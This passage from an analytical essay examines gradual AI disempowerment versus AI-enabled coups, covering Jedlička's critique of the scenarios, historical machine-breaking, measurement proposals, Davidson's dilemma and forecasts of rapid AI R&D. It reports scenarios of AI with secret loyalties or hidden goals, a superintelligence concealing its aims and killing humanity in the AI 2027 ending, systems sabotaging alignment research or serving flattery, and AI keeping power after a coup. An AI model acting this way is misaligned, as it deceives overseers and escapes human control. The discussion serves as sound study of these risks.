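A gradual takeover can happen only if people put up with it for years. Many of the steps described so far would take away somebody's job, say in local decisions or familiar way of life, and people usually object to such losses. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects them to do much more than object, and thinks gradual scenarios are implausible largely because they leave out this reaction.

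### A society that never pushes back

Jedlička argues that two scenarios, Kasirzadeh's perfect storm and the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, contain only positive feedback, which reinforces a change. In these scenarios, companies replace workers, grow richer and use the money to weaken the rules that restrain them. The scenarios leave out negative feedback, which dampens a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. For example, layoffs would also anger voters, give unions a new cause and lead politicians to seek their support, which could slow the replacement of workers.

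Jedlička also thinks the scenarios treat people as onlookers. Both describe society as a set of connected systems, such as the economy and the state. Sociologists have criticised this approach for neglecting conflict and people's ability to act together. Jedlička attributes the neglect to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. The scenarios also tend to assume that AI spreads similarly everywhere, although countries have different laws, unions and welfare systems.

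Jedlička's claim about feedback goes too far, since Kulveit and colleagues accept that states can restrain companies and that educated citizens helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. They also ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because harms in the economy, the state and culture could reinforce one another. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of feedback would be stronger, and Jedlička doesn't settle it either. The critique describes mechanisms that could produce resistance, but leaves it to future research to specify when each would prevail.

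### From grievance to movement

People respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. In Jedlička's example of a bank run, a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, the public's reaction to layoffs would depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether people blamed AI. A backlash could begin long before AI had replaced many workers, or it could never begin if people who had lost their jobs to AI blamed foreign competition or themselves.

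Beliefs have larger effects once people organise around them. Karl Marx predicted a conflict between workers and the owners of capital. Movements that adopted his theory then tried to win that conflict, and their opponents organised to stop them. Jedlička imagines two blocs forming around AI. "AI-loyalists" would include AI companies' employees and everyone else whose income depended on the industry's growth. "Anti-AI radicals" would be people who knew AI mainly for taking their jobs or their independence. The radicals might organise better than earlier opponents of machines, because many would be highly skilled professionals. But they would face human opponents who had money and votes and sincerely wanted to keep AI systems running.

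The size of a movement is hard to predict from the number of unhappy people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why by imagining a crowd of 100 people, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, another needs one other rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person starts and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost equally angry and would look nearly the same in a survey. Jedlička cites this work among the reasons why unrest could seem to start without warning, but it also means that widespread anger may never grow into a movement.

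National institutions would influence the reaction too. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger workers' rights and social insurance, may absorb job losses with less conflict than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies use AI and what people hear about it. A country that kept people in charge could show others that it was possible. Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops is an encouraging precedent, since European farmers still grow very few of them, but they feed their animals imported soya, much of it genetically modified. Similarly, a country could ban AI managers and still buy most of its goods from foreign companies run by AI systems.

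The psychological mechanisms Jedlička describes could work for or against AI. People can become attached to AI systems, as some users of GPT-4o did, and may then campaign for them. Jedlička cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. An AI system that watched people and told them what to do could instead provoke strong *reactance*, the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Reactance is a weaker defence against a comfortable takeover, because people must first feel that they are losing something, and in the invented town nobody banned the public meetings.

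### The social singularity

The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve so quickly that society changes beyond recognition. Jedlička uses *social singularity* for a break that could come earlier, when the expectation of that point becomes powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. A treaty that halted the training of larger models because voters feared them would count as a social singularity, but protests and slow regulators would not. With such a treaty, the forecast of a technological singularity would have prevented it from happening.

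The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported in September that debate about these scenarios had intensified after several AI executives endorsed slowing development for safety reasons. CBS News introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience a month later. Such coverage makes it less likely that a whole society would fail to notice that it was losing control, but it changes the course of AI only if companies or governments then act differently.

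A social singularity wouldn't necessarily favour human control. Governments that expected a decisive technology might race to get it first. Jedlička accepts that rulers could suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. The concept is useful for separating the social reaction from the technology that provokes it, but we can't use it to predict which way the reaction would go or whether it would come in time.

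### What machine-breakers achieved

Jedlička's historical evidence includes two English revolts, one of them by the Luddites, textile workers who feared for their wages and skills. In 1811 and 1812 they smashed machines in workshops and mills. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The Luddites noticed the threat and organised against it at great risk, but they couldn't stop the textile industry from mechanising.

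The Swing Riots, which began in 1830, had more effect. Farm labourers who relied on threshing grain by hand for winter work destroyed hundreds of threshing machines across southern and eastern England. The courts again punished rioters harshly, transporting nearly 500 people to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites on machine-breaking, concluded that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

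One likely reason is that the machines saved farmers little money while labour was cheap, especially since farmers paid local taxes to support labourers without work. A mill owner who gave up machines would have lost customers to one who kept them. If the same pattern holds for AI, resistance will work best where AI saves little money and worst where it gives competitors a large advantage, and a gradual takeover depends mostly on the latter uses.

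### Strikes and polls

Some of the clearest limits on AI have come from strikes. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the resulting contract, studios can't treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, though writers may use it if the studio agrees. In 2025 American video game performers ended a strike of nearly 11 months with a contract that requires their consent before a company makes a digital copy of their voice or movements. During a strike, they can also suspend their consent to new material made with these copies.

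These contracts changed how companies use AI. The unions could win them because the companies still needed writers and performers. The right to suspend consent during a strike helps preserve that need, because a company can't replace the strikers with copies of them. That right would help much less if companies could make equally good voices without copying anyone. And neither union can stop audiences from choosing films or games that people outside the unions made with AI.

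In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Americans also used AI much more in 2025 than in 2021, but their concern could still have been sincere. Someone may wish that nobody used AI to write job applications and use it anyway because other applicants do.

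Unease on this scale could influence elections, but voters may complain about particular harms rather than a loss of influence. A government could respond with age limits for chatbots and retraining for people who lost their jobs, and keep delegating decisions to AI with more public support than before.

### Advisers who would sound the alarm

AI might warn people that they are losing control. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) that the problem would mostly disappear if everyone had a loyal AI representative. The representative would invest their savings as well as anyone else's. It would also tell them if shareholders were losing control of a company, or if voters were losing control of a government, while they could still respond. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that powerful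 people with honest and capable advisers would never ask whether they were about to lose their power.

To keep the advisers loyal, Greenblatt wants AI companies to be required to let outside firms retrain their models. Many firms could then compete to offer the adviser that served its user best, without the AI companies having to publish their models. AI companies would also release new models often, so that the public's advisers were never far behind the companies' internal models.

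Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that such advisers would help but points out that companies and governments would have them too. Someone who sues a large company today usually faces a better legal team, but both sides rely on human brains, and one very clever lawyer may be enough to win. If legal skill depended on computing power, the company could buy more of it. The company's AI systems could also share information and pursue a single plan, while a million citizens' advisers would each have different aims.

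Readers of Kulveit's essay suggested ways to reduce these disadvantages. AI advisers whose users shared some values could negotiate with each other much better than people do, which might help tenants or pensioners to organise. A government could also give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative in a parliament. That would remove inequality inside the parliament, but only if the government was willing to set it up and obey it. Kulveit likewise concludes that people would need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

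A reader who replied to Greenblatt's post questioned whether useful AI advice would come in time. As long as the advice is mediocre, people with more skill and money make better use of it, and they are rarely the people most at risk. By the time the advice is so good that the user's own skill no longer matters, AI can do the user's job too. Suppose an AI adviser correctly tells a warehouse worker that robots will replace her next year and that her vote will then be her only remaining leverage. The warning helps only if many other people hear it and vote the same way. Another reader objected that the powerful are not a single group. Rival parties, companies and agencies would all have strong AI, and some of them would want the worker's support.

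People also ignore good advice. Replies to Greenblatt gave climate change as an example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. Britain has roughly halved its emissions in that time, so the advice was of some use, but it was hard to follow because each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefits with everyone else. A president who ignores a warning about losing power, by contrast, will personally suffer much of the harm. Greenblatt's argument is therefore most convincing for people at the top. If they are the only ones who act on the warnings, the result is a concentration of power, which Greenblatt considers quite plausible.

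Even leaders who heed warnings about losing control could lose to rivals who don't. For example, one of two rival groups might ask its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week, while the other asks for the same thing but insists that its human members stay in charge. If that condition makes the second group somewhat weaker, and the first group destroys it, the surviving group will be the one that gave up control. But this outcome depends on only one group being able to survive. If both can, the second group will be slightly weaker, but its human members will still be in charge.

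### Waiting until the problem is clearer

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss of control until later. People need to prepare for coups and sudden takeovers in advance, because it may be too late once the danger is obvious. A gradual problem would give them time to understand it as it developed and to respond with the help of more capable AI. If everyone were about to lose everything, everyone would have a strong reason to act. Davidson adds that only a few dozen people, such as the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies, might need to agree. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking a promise, which makes cooperation easier.

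Davidson also sketches how coordination could fail. The people who needed to agree might number in the hundreds, because democracies divide power among many officials. They wouldn't expect to die, so they would have weaker personal reasons to act. They might want AI systems to check that the other side was keeping its promises, but each country would refuse to let a foreign system inspect its own for fear of spying. Davidson still thinks it would probably be easy for so few people to coordinate.

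In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud is more worried about everyone else. People without work could influence the state only through activism, and would have much more time for it. Duvenaud thinks states can tolerate road blockades while most people have jobs to go to, but would collapse if 30% or 40% of the population could protest all day. He therefore expects states to restrict civil liberties, which would harm them less than it would today because they would no longer need people to move around freely for work. Wiblin points out the tension in arguing that people would lose their political power because they had become such effective activists. A government facing such a movement might also give in, particularly if it still relied on human police and soldiers.

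How long people can wait before acting depends on how fast their influence declines and how early they notice. For illustration, suppose their influence falls by 5% a year, a reform takes six years to organise, and it fails if their influence has dropped below half its original level, which happens after about 13 and a half years. If people notice when they have lost 20% of their influence, after a little over four years, they can finish the reform in time. If they notice only when they have lost 40%, after about ten years, they are too late. If their influence fell by 10% a year, even noticing at a 20% loss would be too late.

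Davidson's advice is reasonable for detailed remedies, many of which would be guesswork today, but less so for measurement, because nobody can tell how much influence people have lost without a record of how much they had before.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. Economists could track AI's share of output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. Researchers could estimate how much of the most widely consumed culture comes from AI. In politics, they could track how complicated laws have become, how large a part AI plays in making them, and how effectively democratic processes still influence policy.

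Many of these figures would show how much people use AI rather than how much influence they have lost. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code and may be more powerful as a result. Having more options doesn't guarantee influence either. Someone with a remote control for the universe would gain little from it without knowing what the buttons did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that human control may decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority. It suggests following the same systems over time so that researchers could infer the trend before the worst effects occur.

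The forum post also suggests testing officials who approve AI decisions by slipping deliberately flawed cases in among the real ones and counting how many the officials catch. Suppose the invented town's officers had caught 45 out of 50 wrong benefit decisions in the third year and only 10 out of 50 in the tenth. They would have gone from checking decisions to rubber-stamping them, even if the AI system was making fewer mistakes than ever. A commenter warns that this test can miss failures that happen after an official spots a problem, such as an office responding too slowly or doing nothing for fear of legal liability.

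RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* focuses on "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a decision whatever anyone else wants. In a council of nine that decides by majority, any five members form one. AI can erode people's agency by reducing the number of people in such coalitions, by influencing the outcome or by controlling which options people see. The council's nine members could keep all their votes and still lose most of their influence if an AI system only showed them two budgets. RAND recommends testing AI systems for these effects, as developers already test them for dangerous abilities. In the model, erosion ends when a single coalition, as small as possible, decides everything. That coalition could be a handful of human rulers, so reaching this point would not prove that AI had taken over.

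*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of disempowerment for a single person who takes advice from an AI system. The index is what the person could have achieved without the system minus what they can expect to achieve after relying on it, so good advice lowers it. The paper measures both values against the person's original goals and leaves changes in those goals to future work. Even when their goals stay the same, people in the model can lose power, because the more they depend on the advice, the less they can achieve without it. The index would be much harder to apply to a whole country, because there is no similar country without AI to compare it with.

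No government yet has a reliable measure of its citizens' influence. Some people have proposed a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but it has no established series of results. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, so it tracks what AI does more than what people can no longer do. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a single score for how power is shifting among the groups that shape AI or are affected by it.

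Any single score depends on how much weight its designers give to each kind of power. If wealth and votes counted equally, citizens could grow richer while their votes stopped mattering, and the score might not change. Publishing each measure separately would avoid this problem and let people who disagree about which kinds of influence matter work from the same data.

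## Whether deliberate misuse of AI is the greater danger

Nobody in the invented town planned for the council to become powerless, but the same outcome could have been planned. The company that sold the AI system could have lobbied for the hourly reports, drafted the new grant rules and quietly paid for the insurer's discount. Residents would have lived through the same fifteen years, but the cause would have been a company that wanted control. Humans would still be in charge at the end, but control would belong to the company rather than the town's residents.

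Gradual scenarios attribute the loss of control to incentives. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, for example, describes power shifting without anyone acting from malice. Critics object that people have always tried to seize power on purpose, and that AI would be extremely useful to them. A government that looked only at incentives could miss people who deliberately exploit them. Tom Davidson makes a further claim, which needs its own support, that catastrophe is more likely to come from deliberate seizures of power than from gradual loss of control.

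### Seizing power without accomplices

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the main threat, which is that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could seize power without soldiers, officials and workers if AI systems could do their jobs. Even dictators now need these people to fight, carry out orders and keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives two examples of how many people large projects have needed so far: the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon, which employs about 1.5 million.

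Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three conditions that would make a coup easier. First, a leader could openly have military or government AI built to obey him personally instead of the law. Second, a developer could give AI systems a *secret loyalty*, so that they seemed to serve everyone while favouring one person or group. If those systems helped build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, although 80,000 Hours describes these as basic and easy to detect. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's, and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

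Small groups have sometimes seized power without AI. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coups as coordination games, in which officers want to end up on the winning side and plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. A forum post also called *Extreme power concentration* argues that democracies prevent coups mainly through agreement about who the legitimate rulers are, officials who can block decisions, and professional norms. These defences all depend on a plotter needing other people's cooperation.

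Coups are extremely rare in mature democracies, so AI would have to make them much easier before one became likely. Armed forces might also refuse to buy weapons that obey one person. And a developer could train AI to obey the law. Every copy would then refuse an unlawful order, whereas human officers often disagree about whether to obey. Whether AI makes coups easier therefore depends heavily on whose orders it follows, and people will make that choice years before anyone attempts a coup.

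### How coups differ from gradual loss of influence

| | AI-enabled coup | Gradual takeover |
|---|---|---|
| In control at the end | A small group of people | AI systems |
| Intent to take control | Yes | Not needed |
| Why resistance fails | AI replaces the people who could refuse | People depend on AI and have little leverage |
| Timing | Sudden, perhaps after long preparation | Spread over many steps |
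| What people see | Perhaps nothing until the end | Cheaper and better services |
| Who would oppose it | Nearly everyone outside the group | Few people at any one step |
| Main safeguards | Audits, lawful AI, shared control of weapons | Alternatives to AI, widely shared influence |

A coup would make enemies of rival politicians, companies and generals, who would all lose by it and have money and AI systems of their own. A gradual takeover might offer each of them something at every step. For the same reason, safeguards against a coup differ from safeguards against a gradual takeover. An auditor who searched the town's AI system for a secret loyalty would have found nothing, because it was loyal to the council.

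After a coup, some people could still change course, which seems an advantage over a future in which nobody can. But those willing to seize power may be unusually cruel. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years.

A dictatorship also might not last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people would not necessarily be disempowered permanently if power became concentrated, and that anyone predicting this must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single world government would have no rivals. Several governments might also use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world between them, though Hadshar wasn't sure this would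 be technically possible.

### Davidson's dilemma

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson presents defenders of gradual scenarios with a dilemma. If AI is misaligned, people may well lose control, but researchers already study that danger as AI takeover. If AI is aligned, most people may lose their influence, but those who direct the AI can tell it to protect their own, which would concentrate power in their hands.

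Davidson asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power. Even in the worst case, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed on their behalf, then come out and take charge of whatever the systems had won. Davidson concedes that everyone could lose power even if researchers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those dangers had a 20% chance, for example, the chance of everyone losing power this way would be 2%.

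The guess comes from notes that Davidson wrote after a couple of days on the subject and called "very rough", so it is best treated as a ranking. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to the comparison itself, arguing that a danger can be less likely than a coup and still likely enough to deserve attention. Davidson agreed and added a qualification to the post.

AI systems might also fall in between, neither seeking power nor serving people reliably. Davidson thinks gradual scenarios are most distinctive in this case, but doubts that it would last. Developers could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Fairly well-aligned systems would make progress and help build better-aligned successors. If the systems sabotaged the work instead, people would again face the familiar takeover risk.

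They might also do neither. A system that aims only to score well could produce research that looks good and achieves little, without hiding anything. Davidson thinks people would probably notice, but accepts that specifying what people would want on reflection may be very hard, and could get harder as AI becomes more capable.

Krueger doubts that companies would use a solution once they had one. If safe AI required only a single month's delay, careful companies could survive it. If it kept making them less productive, and they shrank by 10% a year relative to careless rivals that started at the same size, they would be less than half as large as those rivals after seven years. Davidson's argument is much stronger if safety requires a single delay than if it keeps reducing productivity. Nobody yet knows which to expect with systems more capable than people, so the middle ground could last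 longer than Davidson thinks.

### Davidson's strongest gradual scenario

Davidson also tried to build the most convincing gradual scenario possible. In it, about 20 companies develop leading AI models in several rival parts of the world, and hundreds more adapt the models for customers. The systems don't try to seize power, but they use more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes.

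People might accept such a bad bargain because it makes them richer than their neighbours. In a hypothetical example, a woman produces 5 units a year by herself. With an AI system, she produces 1,000 and keeps 10. She is now twice as rich as a neighbour who refuses to use AI, so the neighbour has a reason to copy her. If everyone does, everyone's income doubles while 99% of the economy serves no human purpose.

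People then change their beliefs to fit their circumstances. Some say they don't care what happens in 20 years. Those who do care find AI companies distasteful and start fewer of them, and the few who start one come to believe it is harmless. Careful investors can protect their share of the future only by using the same flawed systems.

Davidson found this coherent but improbable, because cultures often change radically when older people die, and Davidson expects people to live much longer by then. One of the paper's co-authors replied that old people lose most of their influence well before death, when they stop working and lose touch, and that the same would happen to nearly everyone. This describes most retired people well, but it fits the leaders in Davidson's dilemma less well, since heads of state and company founders often stay powerful into their eighties.

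This scenario depends on misalignment, unlike the version described earlier, in which companies stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. Davidson also found that version more convincing than expected, partly because the people who still wanted the truth could keep their own wealth but lose every vote on what to do with everyone else's. Davidson still considered it a minor threat, because company employees would have strong reasons to keep truthful models for themselves.

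### Whose orders an aligned AI would follow

Jan Kulveit replied that the dilemma depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, solving alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit was warning about AI that is aligned only in the ordinary sense of doing roughly what its developer wants.

Kulveit expects the AI systems of large institutions to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. If a government's AI is loyal to the state, it may refuse a president's order to drop a programme because the order conflicts with a statute, a treaty and two court rulings. Each refusal could be correct, and after enough of them officials might simply approve what the system proposes. If the AI were loyal to the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both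 the state and its citizens to resist.

Davidson asked why leaders who foresaw this wouldn't adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. These are fair questions, but a president can't lawfully change the goals alone, and a state's official purposes leave much undecided.

AI that obeys the law over any leader is one of the most promising protections against a coup, but it could also leave leaders with little to decide. Such AI is safe for democracy as long as people can change the law and the system follows the new version. The legislature's ability to write and understand laws therefore matters more than the president's ability to overrule the AI.

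Krueger gave a different reason why even leaders might lose control. They could knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then give up control of their AI. Anyone who refused might fall behind and have nothing left to protect. Davidson replied that this scenario requires misaligned AI, since leaders could otherwise hand power to a system that represented their interests. Krueger disagreed, saying that "reality can also just be unfriendly to you". Leaders may have to choose between power now and control later, and AI helps them pursue whichever they choose.

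Agreements to avoid such choices can fail even when everyone would benefit. Suppose two countries would save a total of 100 units by slowing down together, but each insists on getting 60. They will reach no deal, even though both understand the danger. Krueger pointed to this kind of bargaining problem. David Duvenaud asked why leaders would listen to truthful AI advisers when they so often choose bad human ones now.

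These replies show that everyone could lose control even if alignment were solved, but not that the most powerful people probably would. For everyone to lose power, nearly every leader would have to make a bad bargain or be unable to escape one, whereas power becomes concentrated if even a few of them keep theirs. Davidson's ranking therefore still stands, though a factor of ten is hard to justify in either direction.

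### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit's comparison with the British king, who no longer controls the taxes collected in his name, could apply to presidents as well as shareholders. One commenter objected that kings had lost their power through violence, and cited a series of conflicts.

Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded in 1649. His son regained the throne under tighter limits. James II also defied Parliament and lost the throne in 1688. The American colonies rebelled against George III, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. British kings then gave up their remaining powers peacefully, having seen what happened to monarchs who resisted. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems overthrowing some governments by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to a sudden takeover.

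British history partly supports both of them. Force settled who would win an open conflict between king and Parliament, but much of the monarch's power faded later without any fighting. No monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since Queen Anne in 1708. William IV dismissed a government in 1834 but had to take its prime minister back within months, because he couldn't find another who could control the House of Commons. The king still had the legal right to dismiss a government, but he no longer had enough support to make the dismissal last.

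Another commenter added that medieval kings were less powerful than they claimed, because they depended on landowners and nobles. Kings were useful for settling disputes among the nobles, but their position became harder to justify once they no longer needed the nobles. Rulers who used AI to stop depending on other people might similarly find that nobody had a reason to keep them.

The comparison with Charles I is limited because Parliament wanted his power, fought for it and knew how to use it. In a gradual takeover, AI systems might make no demands, so leaders would have less warning than Charles had, but they would also have no opponent to stop them from taking the power back.

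### Attacks that interrupt or speed up the process

People could also misuse AI to cause destruction, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A severe attack could interrupt a gradual takeover by destroying the data centres and power supplies that AI needs, or by frightening governments into restricting it. People would regain some influence over AI, but only after suffering terrible harm.

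Smaller attacks could have the opposite effect. If hackers used AI to attack hospitals every week, hospitals might hand their defence to AI because human staff reacted too slowly. Governments might adopt automated surveillance to find people planning biological attacks. Each response would be understandable, and people might never reverse it if the threat continued. This resembles Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, except that here society gives AI more control instead of collapsing.

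Fear of such attacks also complicates efforts to spread power. If only one government or company had the most capable AI, fewer people could use it to build a biological weapon, but nobody could resist its owner. Giving everyone access would reverse both effects. 80,000 Hours doubts that the choice is always this stark, because developers could share models with strong safeguards, or give full access only to trusted bodies such as legislatures and auditors.

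Plotters can also use cyberattacks directly in a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hackers who break into an automated army could take control of its weapons as well as disable them. A successful intruder would gain more in a country that has automated more of its forces.

### How gradual dependence could make a coup easier

Gradual change could remove the obstacles to a coup even if nobody intended it to. If a plot needs the cooperation of 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that all stay silent is less than 1%. If the government automates most of their jobs to save money, and the plot then needs only 50 people, the chance rises to about 61%. With five people, it is about 95%. Real accomplices influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a government could make itself much easier to overthrow through a series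 of reasonable decisions to save money.

Dependence on AI also gives leverage to anyone plotting to seize power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people might come to need AI systems controlled by a handful of companies to take part in society. One of those companies could then threaten to withdraw its systems. Citizens who had lost their jobs couldn't strike in response, and those who relied on the company's AI for news might not find out what it was doing.

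Deliberate misuse of AI could also be gradual, and might never need to become a coup. In a scenario by 80,000 Hours, a fictional company called Apex AI obtains three of the nine seats on a council that oversees all American AI development, and supplies the council's security and advice. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. Few people object, because the advice they get from AI systems also favours the merger. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control openly, but they already get what they want.

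Qureshi doubted that citizens of a democracy would give up political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar replied that citizens might keep the vote. Parties could use biased AI to choose candidates acceptable to the technology companies, and the candidates would compete to offer the largest payments to people without work. Voters would become richer and have little reason to complain, while a few people decided foreign policy and investment. Hadshar thinks such gradual changes could be as dangerous as coups but, when asked to choose, found deliberate actors more worrying.

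It is reasonable to judge deliberate misuse the greater danger in the near future, because a coup needs only one ambitious group with obedient AI, and ambitious groups are common. But the ranking matters less if gradual dependence on AI makes a coup possible. A country that kept enough people in its army and civil service to refuse an unlawful order would protect itself against both a coup and a gradual loss of control.

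A coup could also end in an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and would have too few human helpers to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves.

Some protections against misuse by one group would make misuse by another easier. Audits for secret loyalties make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but Hadshar notes that they would also stop a well-meaning company from giving itself a way to disable its systems if a government used them against its own citizens. Stronger government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback, because it gives officials more control over technology they might misuse. The forum post on power concentration suggests requiring several parties to approve any consequential action, and using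 AI models with different allegiances to check one another. This works only while the parties remain independent, which is less likely if they all rely on the same supplier.

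## Whether rapid AI progress would cut the gradual phase short

Scott Alexander doubted the ascended economy because superintelligence would probably arrive before it could form, and the same doubt applies to every gradual scenario. The invented town took fifteen years to lose the ability to run itself. If AI went from useful to far beyond human ability in one or two years, the council would still have its finance officers and public meetings when an AI system, or a few people in charge of one, became able to seize the whole country.

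A fast takeoff doesn't have to end in a sudden takeover, as the flash economy scenario shows. But it would leave much less time for laws, skills and preferences to adapt, and it would bring forward the point at which an AI system could take power by force. If that point is close, people who work on gradual takeover may be preparing for something that won't have time to happen.

### The intelligence explosion

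The main reason to expect such speed is the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes it as the idea that the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter still. Once AI systems could do AI research as well as people, a company could run many of them at once to build better systems, which would then do the research even faster.

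In one version of the argument, AI progress speeds up without new chips or data centres. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained this *software-only singularity* to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. A company has a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data. Better AI uses both more efficiently, which produces better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. The company might get ten years of progress in six months.

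Better AI speeds up AI research, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or dies down depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose AI software takes 12 months to double in quality. If each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, the first five take 33 months and the next five take less than six. Someone following the news would see fairly ordinary progress for almost three years and then a jump. If each doubling takes 30% longer instead, the first five take nine years and the next five take another 34 years.

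*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario built on this argument. In it, AI automates all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, officials and companies come to trust a superintelligence that hides its goals, and they let it build a robot economy. It then kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control, but a small committee directs the most powerful systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

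AI progress has been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted on most quantitative measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% after seeing data up to July 2026. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

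### Progress inside the laboratories

The newest evidence for a feedback loop comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

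Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The research group Epoch AI has also found faster progress, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error.

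In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set its research priorities, and it expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments. Udinmwen (2026) reports later, more mixed figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running its models.

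### From a day's work to a year's

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

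If that trend continued, the horizon would double every 3.6 months from its starting point of 27 hours. It would reach a working month (167 hours) after 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months, and a working year (2,000 hours) after 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

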